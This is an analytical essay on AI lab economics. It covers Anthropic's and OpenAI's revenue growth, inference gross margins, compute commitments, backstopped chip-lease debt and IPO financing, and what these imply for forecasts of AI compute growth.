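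Revenue growth can look exponential for years if each new wave of growth arrives before the last has run out. A forecaster then has to guess how many waves are left. Agents that complete large projects could start another, as could agents that do office work outside programming. If no new wave comes, annual growth might slow to 2-fold, then 1.5-fold, then the 20% to 30% of mature technology companies.

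The opposing view is that AI isn't confined to a single market it could saturate, because it could eventually do most kinds of paid work. If revenue started at about $100 billion and tripled every year, it would grow about 10-fold every two years, reaching $1 trillion in two years, $10 trillion in four and $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, in six. You and Bye call this a very naive extrapolation and don't offer it as a forecast. Revenue also isn't directly comparable to GDP, which subtracts what companies pay their suppliers.

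The calculation is still useful because it limits how long the disagreement can last. Either revenue growth slows within about six years or AI reshapes the whole economy. The time limit depends heavily on the growth rate. Starting from $131 billion, revenue would reach the size of a $110 trillion world economy in 6 years at 3-fold annual growth, nearly 8 at the recent 2.4-fold rate and almost 17 at 1.5-fold. Some tests would come sooner, since at 3-fold growth the leading labs would match the revenue of the largest technology companies within one or two years.

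Revenue projections depend on whether growth comes from better models or wider adoption, because adoption of a given model eventually runs out, while better models can keep creating new uses. Rao said that Anthropic's existing customers were on course to spend more than five times as much within a year. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900 over the year to September 2026, nearly the same proportional increase as revenue. Neither figure distinguishes the two sources of growth, because a company may spend more when the model improves or when more of its staff start using the same one.

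Growth has slowed since You and Bye wrote. The companies' combined revenue run rate nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026, then took about four months to double again. At the pace from August to October, the next doubling would take nine months. Anthropic warned investors that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. This fits the view that the coding-driven surge in revenue is leveling off.

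But a shortage of compute would also slow revenue growth. Anthropic was turning away usage in the spring, then bought far more compute in the third quarter, and its revenue run rate jumped in October. If capacity was limiting sales, some of the slowdown is weak evidence about demand. This explanation works less well for OpenAI, whose customers haven't been increasing their spending, according to Landymore.

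## Anthropic's accounts and how inference gross margin limits the training budget

A revenue forecast doesn't settle how much a lab can spend on research, because part of every dollar goes to running the models that earned it. What remains is gross profit, which equals revenue times the inference gross margin. Without outside money or savings, the budget identity reduces to

research compute = margin × revenue − other costs.

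Suppose a lab has $10 billion in revenue. Its gross profit is $4 billion at a 40% gross margin and $6 billion at 60%. If it spent all of its gross profit on training, the higher margin would raise its training budget by half. If it first had to pay $3 billion for salaries and other costs, the higher margin would raise its training budget from $1 billion to $3 billion.

The margin doesn't change the lab's total compute budget, which is revenue minus other costs, or $7 billion in both cases. At a 40% margin, the lab spends $6 billion of that on serving customers and $1 billion on research, while at 60% it spends $4 billion and $3 billion. Two labs with the same revenue and compute budget can therefore improve their models at very different speeds.

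### The 2025 shortfall

Epoch AI pieced together Anthropic's 2025 accounts from reports in The Information. On revenue of $4.5 billion and a 40% gross margin, inference cost $2.7 billion and gross profit was $1.8 billion. Training cost $4.1 billion, so gross profit covered about 44% of that. A 60% margin would have raised gross profit to $2.7 billion, or 66% of the training cost.

Even 44% is a generous estimate of the share of training that gross profit could cover, because Anthropic spent another $2.9 billion on staff and other costs. If gross profit went to those costs first, investors paid for all of the training and the remaining $1.1 billion of other costs. Even a 100% gross margin would not have covered training and other costs, which together came to $7 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue. To cover them, Anthropic would have needed revenue of $17.5 billion at a 40% margin, or $11.7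 billion at 60%.

Epoch AI's figures use Anthropic's projections from December 2025. The company's later securities filing shows slightly more revenue and a larger compute bill. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private-company research firm, puts revenue for the year at $4.585 billion and compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months at $4.381 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a fourth-quarter ratio of revenue to compute spending of 0.69, which implies a bill of about $3.0 billion for that quarter. That brings compute spending for the year to $7.3 billion, or 1.6 times revenue, compared with Epoch AI's $6.8 billion, or 1.5 times revenue. If the 40% margin is right, research compute cost about $4.6 billion, and gross profit was enough to pay for 40% of it.

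The margin probably rose steeply during 2025. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, 135% more than a year earlier. That implies a cost of about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that period was $1.16 billion, so the margin was about 12%. For 2024, Tunguz gives a margin of −94%, meaning Anthropic spent $1.94 on compute for each dollar of revenue.

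Anthropic's gross margin was about 85% in the first half of 2026 (Palazzolo, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*). Gross profit rose about a hundredfold in a year, from roughly $0.14 billion to $13.9 billion, while revenue rose 14-fold.

### Close to break-even in 2026

Anthropic added third-quarter results in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2. The table's 2026 revenue and operating results come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The compute figures combine Sacra's totals, Tully's ratios and a growth rate from MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Other costs are the remainder.

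| $ billion | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute ÷ revenue | Other costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 | – | – |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 | – | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 0.72 | 3.0 | −1.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 0.48 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
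| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 0.58 | 7.7 | −0.6 |

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue minus its other costs paid for about 93% of its $18.8 billion compute bill, leaving $1.26 billion uncovered. In 2025, it paid for 24% of the compute bill, according to Epoch AI's figures.

Whether the remaining 7% came from investors depends on which costs one counts. The third quarter's other costs include $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without them, revenue would have covered all costs with $1.4 billion left over. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, reports an adjusted operating profit of $4.1 billion for the nine months, which excludes the donation charges, legal settlements and share-based pay. By that measure, Anthropic could have bought 22% more compute without outside money. But share-based pay is a kind of outside capital, because existing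 shareholders bear the cost through dilution. The strict figure, with only the donation charges removed, is therefore probably the better guide to what customers paid for.

The cash figures look even healthier. Tully reports operating cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half, and Sacra reports $6.6 billion over nine months, which implies about $2.7 billion in the loss-making third quarter. American accounting rules count interest received as operating cash flow, so some of this was probably interest on money that investors had supplied earlier. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, which would earn about $1.2 billion a quarter at an illustrative 4% a year.

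Anthropic made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its only profitable quarter of the last seven, and a temporary discount on data center rent helped. The full rent for xAI's data centers is $1.25 billion a month, but Analytics Drift found in a filing by SpaceX, xAI's parent company, that Anthropic paid less in May and June while it was moving in. A 39% discount on those two months' rent would account for the entire profit.

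### What short-term compute cost

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to the donation charges and its $5.0 billion of short-term compute. The company normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). The $5.0 billion is the full price of the short-term compute, and only part of it is the extra cost of buying late.

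The filing doesn't include a figure for the extra cost of buying late. A 13% premium over multi-year prices would make it $0.57 billion, the same as the operating loss, and a 50% premium would make it $1.7 billion.

The change in adjusted operating margin can be used to roughly estimate the actual premium. The margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third, largely because of short-term compute, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Four percentage points of third-quarter revenue is about $0.7 billion. If the premium explains the whole decline, it was around 16%. It could have been higher if Anthropic had already bought some expensive compute in the second quarter, because the comparison would then miss part of the cost.

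In a takeoff model, a surge in revenue therefore buys less compute than it would at the usual price. At a 50% premium, $5.0 billion buys what $3.3 billion would have bought under a long contract. Anthropic's compute spending rose 78% between the second and third quarters, but if all the short-term purchases were new and carried that premium, the compute it bought rose only about 48%, roughly in line with revenue.

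### From 1.5 to 0.6

Anthropic's ratio of compute spending to revenue dropped because inference and other compute spending both fell relative to revenue, by similar amounts. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent 60 cents of each revenue dollar on inference and 91 cents on research compute in 2025, for a ratio of 1.5. In the first half of 2026, it spent 15 cents on inference and 40 cents on other compute, which was mostly research. Research compute spending still grew, from $4.1 billion in 2025 to an annual rate of around $13 billion.

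A ratio below 1 doesn't by itself show that revenue can pay for compute, because revenue must also cover other costs. In the third quarter, these came to a third of revenue even without the donation charges, so the highest ratio Anthropic could have paid for from revenue was about 0.67. Its actual ratio was 0.58. In the first half of 2025 the ratio was 2.0, which required money from investors.

Anthropic's growth in 2026 was close to revenue-financed, in that customers' payments roughly covered its costs. It is much less clear that revenue limited its spending. The company raised $65 billion in late May, about three and a half times its compute bill for the first nine months of the year, so it could have spent far more than its revenue if enough compute had been for sale. Its rationing of customers in the spring and its expensive purchases in the summer also suggest that it was short of chips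 rather than money. The ratio of 0.58 is therefore probably a result of the chip shortage and not evidence that Anthropic follows a revenue rule.

The improvement is also partly a one-time gain. Raising the margin from 40% to 85% multiplies the gross profit on each dollar of revenue by 2.1. From 85%, even cutting inference costs to zero would multiply it by only 1.18. Further growth in self-funded research therefore has to come almost entirely from more revenue or from holding down other costs. A modeler who extrapolated from 2025 and 2026 would be assuming that margins can rise that much every year.

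Compute spending already grew faster than revenue in the third quarter. If both kept growing at those rates for one more quarter, the ratio of compute spending to revenue would reach 0.70. With other costs still at a third of revenue, Anthropic would then be spending slightly more than it earned.

### Why margins are hard to compare

Outside estimates of Anthropic's margin in 2026 range from 44% to 85%. PitchBook (2026), which tracks private companies, put it at about 44% for the second quarter. Galileo Research (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that the margin rose from 38% to more than 70% as Anthropic's revenue run rate grew from $9 billion to $44 billion. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in a passage Tunguz quotes, that compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, while Anthropic's revenue has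 reached $50 million per megawatt. Those figures imply a margin of 70% to 80%.

Some of these margin estimates are too low to fit Anthropic's total compute spending. At a 44% margin, inference would have cost $6.5 billion in the second quarter, but Anthropic spent only $5.6 billion on all compute and infrastructure. Even if all of that had gone to inference, the margin on compute alone would have been 52%. PitchBook's estimate could still be right if it counts costs other than compute.

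The largest of those other costs may be the cloud companies' share of sales. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic books these sales at the full price and lists the cloud company's cut as a sales and marketing cost. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and inference costs $15. Anthropic's method gives a margin of 85%. Counting only the $80 it receives gives 81%, and treating the cloud company's $20 as a cost of the sale gives 65%. In all three cases Anthropic has $65 left for research and everything else. A modeler who applies the 85% margin to the full $100 needs to subtract the $20 under other costs.

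Free users cause a similar problem. A lab with $10 billion in revenue might spend $3 billion serving paying customers and $2 billion serving free users. Its gross margin is 50% if it counts both costs, and 70% if it treats the free service as marketing. The choice matters more for OpenAI, whose ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, than for Anthropic, which gets 79% of its revenue from usage fees, mostly paid by businesses.

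The hardest costs to separate are those of research and customer service, because the same chips can do both and Anthropic has to decide how to allocate the cost of idle hours. Moving $2 billion from one category to the other would have changed its margin for the first half of 2026 by 12 percentage points without changing its profit. Kahn's article gives $9.7 billion as the cost of computing for research in that half-year, but the whole compute bill was $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes, so the larger figure probably covers all research costs, including salaries. If serving customers took $2.4 billion of the compute bill, at most about $6.5 billion was left for research. At SemiAnalysis's 70% margin, that remainder would have been $4.1 billion.

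For these reasons, the ratio of total compute spending to revenue is a safer model input than the gross margin. It doesn't depend on how a lab divides its chips between uses, although the treatment of cloud sales still affects it. As Sacra points out, however, the ratio doesn't establish a gross margin. A forecaster who needs a figure for research compute still has to guess how the lab divides its compute.

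OpenAI's accounts contrast with Anthropic's, even though there is no agreed figure for OpenAI's gross margin. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had audited costs of $34 billion in 2025 and revenue of $13.07 billion. Epoch AI estimates that around $17 billion of the costs were compute, which leaves about $17 billion for everything else. If that is right, revenue couldn't have covered the other costs even if inference had been free, unless a good part of them were non-cash. A higher margin would have reduced OpenAI's need for investors' money, but revenue would still have paid for little or none of its training.

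### Prices, rivals and scarce chips

Muppidi's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* suggests that both labs have found their margins hard to predict. The most obvious threat to margins is falling prices. Labs charge by the token, a piece of text a few characters long. Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, or about 3.4% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been.

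When a lab cuts its price by a fraction x and the cost of each token stays the same, the number of tokens it must sell to keep the same gross profit rises by a factor of

m ÷ (m − x),

where m is the margin before the cut. For Anthropic's 3.4% reduction at an 85% margin, the factor is 1.04, so it needed only 4% more usage to make up for the lower price. The table shows what would happen if the price halved.

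| Margin before the cut | Margin after the price halves | Tokens needed for the same gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 70% | 2.4 times as many |
| 70% | 40% | 3.5 times as many |
| 60% | 20% | 6 times as many |
| 50% | 0% | No amount is enough |

A lab with a high margin can survive a price war that would leave a weaker rival with nothing to spend on research. But to keep its gross profit unchanged, the high-margin lab must sell 2.4 times the volume, which takes 2.4 times as much inference compute. When chips are scarce, it may have to take them from research.

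How far prices fall depends mostly on how good the alternatives are. Sacra describes OpenAI as cutting prices aggressively to win developers, and many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic, moving work to whichever has the better model for the task. Some large customers are also building on models whose weights anyone can download. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, based its Composer 2.5 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which gives it more control over its inference costs. SemiAnalysis, whose argument is relayed in a post by DeLong, considers open models noticeably worse for serious knowledge work and therefore thinks they put little pressure on the price of the best models. For that to remain true, open models would have to stay noticeably worse with each new release.

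Cheaper inference helps a lab unless competitors force it to pass on all the savings. If cost and price both halve, the margin stays the same and the lab needs twice the volume to earn the same gross profit. Costs can still fall. A later analysis by PitchBook (2026) explains that a model can read a whole prompt in one pass but writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the entire model from memory. Serving many customers in one batch spreads that work among them, so a busy chip produces tokens much more cheaply than a half-used one. Saving and reusing parts of prompts also lowers costs. But the memory chips are scarce, and AI agents that work for hours use far more computation per customer than a chatbot does.

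Scarce compute can raise or lower a lab's margins. SemiAnalysis expects chips and power to remain short through at least 2027, which would let any lab with capacity charge according to what the work is worth to the customer. A shortage also raises what the lab pays for compute, as Anthropic found in the third quarter. The lab gains if it signed long contracts before prices rose, and loses if it has to buy at the last minute. Anthropic is moving towards the first position, with agreements that 22V Research (2026) estimates would take it from 2 gigawatts of capacity at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. But if its rivals expand in the same way, the shortage that supports today's prices will end when Anthropic has the most capacity to fill.

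## Anthropic's data centers and borrowing against revenue not yet earned

Anthropic's annualized revenue was under $9 billion when it announced its $50 billion American buildout in November 2025. By August 2026, Epoch AI had traced $49.7 billion of debt behind the project, $34.5 billion of it for chips and $15.2 billion for the buildings to house them. Companies separate from Anthropic took out all of these loans.

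### The chip lease

The larger deal gives Anthropic more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom. It works like this:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the chips for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows $34.5 billion from investors, led by funds that the asset manager Apollo runs.
3. AI XPV Platform buys racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the collateral.
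4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and pay off the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. If a sale doesn't raise enough, Broadcom pays what is still owed on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

Broadcom's promise is a backstop, a commitment by a stronger company to cover part of the lenders' losses if the borrower or tenant stops paying. Broadcom puts up no cash at the start.

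If the lease payments had to repay the whole debt in five equal installments at 6% interest, they would be about $8.2 billion a year. That is nearly as much as Anthropic was earning when it announced the buildout, but only a tenth of its run rate in October 2026.

| Part of the debt | $ billion | Interest rate | Place in line | Broadcom's backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Senior | Yes |
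| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | Senior | Yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | Junior | No |

The 2.75-point gap between A2 and B looks like the price of Anthropic's credit without Broadcom. Epoch AI treats it as an upper limit on what the backing is worth, because B lenders also get their money back last. Suppose Anthropic defaults when AI XPV Platform owes the full $34.5 billion:

| Racks sell for | Senior lenders get from the sale | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders get |
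|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $30 billion | $0 | $2 billion |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $0 |
| $0 | $0 | $29 billion | $0 |

In the top row, the junior lenders lose more than half their money, while the senior lenders would lose nothing even without Broadcom. Some of the extra interest on B compensates lenders for that risk. If all of it came from the lack of Broadcom's backing, that backing would be saving Anthropic about $660 million a year in interest on A2.

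The rates can't show how much investors would have lent without Broadcom's backing. Some might have refused to lend at any rate, and selling $30 billion of unbacked debt might have required an interest rate above 8.5%.

### Loans for the buildings

The $15.2 billion pays for 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity at five sites, with loans of $1.3 billion to $5.7 billion each. At every site, a project company borrows the money, builds the data center and rents it to the cloud company Fluidstack, which sublets it to Anthropic. The investors lent before construction began. Google has promised to cover part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

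The developer TeraWulf raised $3.2 billion for the Lake Mariner site, and Fluidstack will lease the buildings for an initial ten years. If Fluidstack misses its rent, Google can pay it and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

The Lake Mariner lenders still charge 7.75%, two percentage points more than the lenders on the A2 chip debt. Google's support begins only when the lease does, so until then the lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. Epoch AI thinks the rate partly reflects the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's promise.

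### Whose credit the lenders trusted

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit compute growth in the near term. Investors will lend against a long lease if an established supplier takes on part of the risk, so a lab doesn't need the cash to buy its chips. Since the labs now earn much more than Anthropic did in 2025, Epoch AI expects them to be able to finance much larger projects.

But only $4.5 billion of the $49.7 billion, or 9%, had no support from Broadcom or Google. The other $45.2 billion is evidence that investors trust those two companies, both of which profit when labs use more TPUs.

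Lenders may have provided most of the money after Anthropic's revenue jumped, although Epoch AI writes that investors assembled much of the financing in early 2026, before the jump. The unbacked chip debt closed around June, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *黑石被曝投资Anthropic次级债90亿美元，票息10%* (2026), and Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May. If the rest of the chip debt closed at the same time, about 70% of the money came from lenders who could already see the revenue. The building loans are probably a better test of lending ahead of revenue, but Google supported all of them.

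A second chip deal, in October 2026, is more informative about Anthropic's own credit. It has the same structure, with a new company leasing the chips to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom's support equals the senior part of the debt, according to its *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* puts that part at about $43.5 billion.

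| | Chip deal of mid-2026 | Chip deal of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $34.5 billion | $63 billion |
| Backed by Broadcom | $30 billion (87%) | $43.5 billion (69%) |
| Not backed | $4.5 billion | $19.5 billion |
| Interest rate on the unbacked part | 8.5% | 10%, plus a discount and fees |

So the unbacked part more than quadrupled in a few months, which counts against the objection, but it also became more expensive. Doubts about Anthropic may not explain all of the higher cost, since Chang (2026), in *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return*, describes rising financing costs for AI infrastructure generally. But demand for the junior debt may have been thin. Blackstone was the only lender that had committed to it, reportedly for $9 billion, so the deal may still have needed other lenders for the rest.

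Anthropic's credit rating is another obstacle. The rating firm KBRA gave the company a BB+ in June, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026). BB+ is one step below investment grade, and many bond funds can buy only investment-grade debt.

Larger deals will therefore probably keep needing suppliers' credit, which is also limited. Broadcom's two backstops total as much as $72.5 billion, and it has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). The rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that several such deals in quick succession would increase the company's risk.

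Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs through 2028. The October deal covers about 1.5 gigawatts, so chips cost roughly $35 billion to $42 billion per gigawatt in the two deals. At that price, chips for 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion to $840 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed 69% of that, its exposure would start at around $480 billion to $580 billion and shrink as the labs made their payments. Epoch AI's conclusion seems right for the next year or so, but much less secure for a takeoff in which compute budgets keep tripling.

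### Ordering before anyone knows the demand

A lab that can borrow still has to decide how much compute to order. In a February 2026 interview, Dario Amodei argued that ordering too much could destroy a company (Fortune, 2026). Data centers take one to two years to build or reserve, so a lab has to commit before it knows what its customers will want.

Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was about $10 billion annualized at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could in principle order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But Amodei said that if the company did this and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion, and the shortfall would be $750 billion a year. If the tenfold growth arrived a year late,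 the shortfall would be $900 billion.

Amodei was fairly confident about how fast the technology would improve but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow very powerful AI within a year or two but could take longer, so a lab could be right about AI progress and still go bankrupt.

Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year and expects its revenue to triple annually. The compute it orders today arrives in two years, when it expects to earn $90 billion. Each dollar of compute can support at most two dollars of sales, and other costs will be $10 billion.

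| Demand when the compute arrives | Profit or loss after ordering $60 billion a year | Profit or loss after ordering $25 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $90 billion, as forecast | +$20 billion | +$15 billion |
| $40 billion, because revenue only doubles each year | −$30 billion | +$5 billion |
| $30 billion, because growth is a year late | −$40 billion | −$5 billion |

The smaller order costs the lab $5 billion in profit if the forecast is right, but saves it $35 billion if growth is a year late. A careful lab will therefore order less compute than its best guess of demand would justify, so a takeoff model that matches compute to expected revenue will tend to overestimate spending.

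However, the table understates the downside of the smaller order. If demand matches the forecast, the lab turns away $40 billion of sales, which rivals may pick up, and has no compute left over for research. Amodei thought that labs make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it. By that logic, Anthropic's profitable second quarter, which followed a spring of rationing customers, was a sign that it had ordered too little.

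Whether a $40 billion loss bankrupts the lab depends on its savings and its investors. If growth is exactly a year late, the lab makes $20 billion the following year, and an investor who knew that would cover the loss. But nobody can tell at the time whether growth is late or has stopped, and the lab would be asking for money just after missing its forecast.

### $900 billion of commitments

Anthropic has since signed far larger contracts. Its filing of November 2, 2026 listed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, and an amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the amounts due in the first year and by the end of 2030, from which the rest follows:

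| Period | $ billion | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

The total leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Later in November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The sale came to $81 billion at pricing, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (The Irish Times, *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO*, 2026). The underwriters then used an option to buy more shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, and the rest went to existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven companies, including Broadcom, Google,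 Microsoft and Nvidia.

Anthropic's IPO is better evidence than the chip loans that investors will back the company itself, because no supplier guaranteed the shares. It raised about 20 times as much as the unbacked debt of mid-2026, even though Ruwitch (2026), in *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*, describes growing concern about an AI bubble. Shareholders also can't demand repayment if revenue comes late, so unlike loans, the money from the IPO protects against the forecasting error that worried Amodei.

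Anthropic now has roughly $249 billion, before fees, including the $131 billion that Mowshowitz reports it already held. If its revenue stays at October's run rate of $81 billion and a third of that goes to costs other than compute, the remaining $54 billion a year would fall about $222 billion short of its commitments through 2030. Its cash would cover that shortfall, but the payments outside the stated total could use up what was left, depending on when they fall due. If revenue halved and non-compute costs stayed the same, the money would run out during 2029.

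Anthropic could get out of some contracts before then. About $214 billion of the November 2 total is subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Either side can end the $1.25 billion-a-month agreement for xAI's data centers on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing, quoted by Willison (2026). But Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), although it pays only as they deliver it.

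## OpenAI and outside capital that depends on revenue growth

Anthropic's revenue covered most of its compute bill in 2026, but OpenAI still spends far more than it earns. In 2025, OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and about $34 billion in costs. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives the most detailed breakdown, based on audited accounts that Zitron saw and the Financial Times also checked.

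| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.1 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Research and development | 7.8 | 19.2 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| General and administrative | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Operating loss | 8.8 | 20.9 |

After paying its cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running its models for customers, OpenAI had $5.6 billion of its 2025 revenue left, equal to 29% of what it spent on research that year.

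The figures don't give a total for compute, but they show that OpenAI paid $17.2 billion to Microsoft, which rents data centers to it. Of this, $10.6 billion was for research and $6.0 billion was part of the cost of revenue. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, so most of the money Microsoft received was probably for compute. The operating loss was larger than both the Microsoft payments and the reported compute spending. Apart from non-cash costs, investors in effect paid for all of OpenAI's compute and some of its other costs.

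OpenAI's net loss of $38.5 billion does not reflect its spending well. It includes a $41.55 billion charge, mostly from revaluing investors' convertible stakes in the year OpenAI became a for-profit company, and excludes $21.8 billion of losses assigned to other owners. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts the loss without the charge at about $8 billion. But subtracting the charge from the full net loss of $60.35 billion, which includes the other owners' losses, leaves $18.8 billion, close to the operating loss.

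### Whether revenue tracks compute

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, says that revenue and compute drive each other. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), she writes that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought in customers faster. The table lists Friar's figures for data center capacity and run rate alongside Epoch AI's estimates of computing power, measured in Nvidia H100 chips.

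| End of year | Capacity, gigawatts | Computing power, H100 equivalents | Run rate, $ billion | Revenue for the year, $ billion | Run rate per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 2 | about 1 | $20,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 | 6 | 3.7 | $15,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.7 million | 20 | 13.1 | $12,000 |

Over two years, OpenAI's compute capacity grew 9.5-fold and its revenue run rate grew 10-fold. This close match depends on measuring compute in gigawatts. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold, and revenue per unit of computing power fell by about 40%.

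Even a perfect match over three dates would fit several explanations. A shortage of compute may have held back sales, as Friar argues, so that each new data center brought in more revenue. Friar also claims that revenue paid for the compute. OpenAI's 2025 accounts rule this out literally, because its loss exceeded its entire compute bill, but growing revenue could still have persuaded investors to pay for the compute.

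Alternatively, investors may have funded the growth of both revenue and compute. Their money paid for data centers, a fivefold increase in sales and marketing, and a free service that turns some users into subscribers. The two would then have risen together even if neither had much effect on the other.

Anthropic's experience suggests that revenue doesn't have to follow compute closely. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue run rate more than tripled while its compute spending rose by about an eighth.

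OpenAI's own figures for autumn 2026 also fit Friar's claim badly. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI's capacity would grow 2.5- to 3-fold in 2026, which is 16% to 20% every two months at a steady pace. If its run rate had grown at the same pace, it would have risen from $50 billion at the end of September to between $58 billion and $60 billion by the end of November. It was still $50 billion, which Forlini reports was about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations, implying that the company had expected about $62 billion.

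Sources blamed the shortfall partly on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, which suggests weak demand rather than a shortage of compute. But OpenAI hasn't published its capacity for those months, and a delayed data center would also have held back sales. The relationship between compute and revenue may still hold over the full year. The same forecasts put OpenAI at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which implies a revenue run rate of $50 billion to $60 billion at $10 billion per gigawatt.

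### Spending and losses in 2026

In May, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that the company expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 (The Standard, *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*, 2026). That is about three times the 2025 figure and well above the $35 billion in revenue OpenAI now expects for 2026.

Higher revenue has not reduced OpenAI's need for outside money. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* describes an earlier plan to burn $25 billion in cash in 2026 on revenue of $30 billion. Forecast revenue has since risen by $5 billion, but forecast cash burn has risen by $20 billion, to $45 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). If customers pay promptly, so that revenue roughly equals cash received, OpenAI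 now expects to spend about $25 billion more than it planned, five times the increase in revenue.

Reports of OpenAI's third-quarter loss differ because they use different measures. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives an operating loss of about $13.5 billion. The adjusted figure is lower because it excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026).

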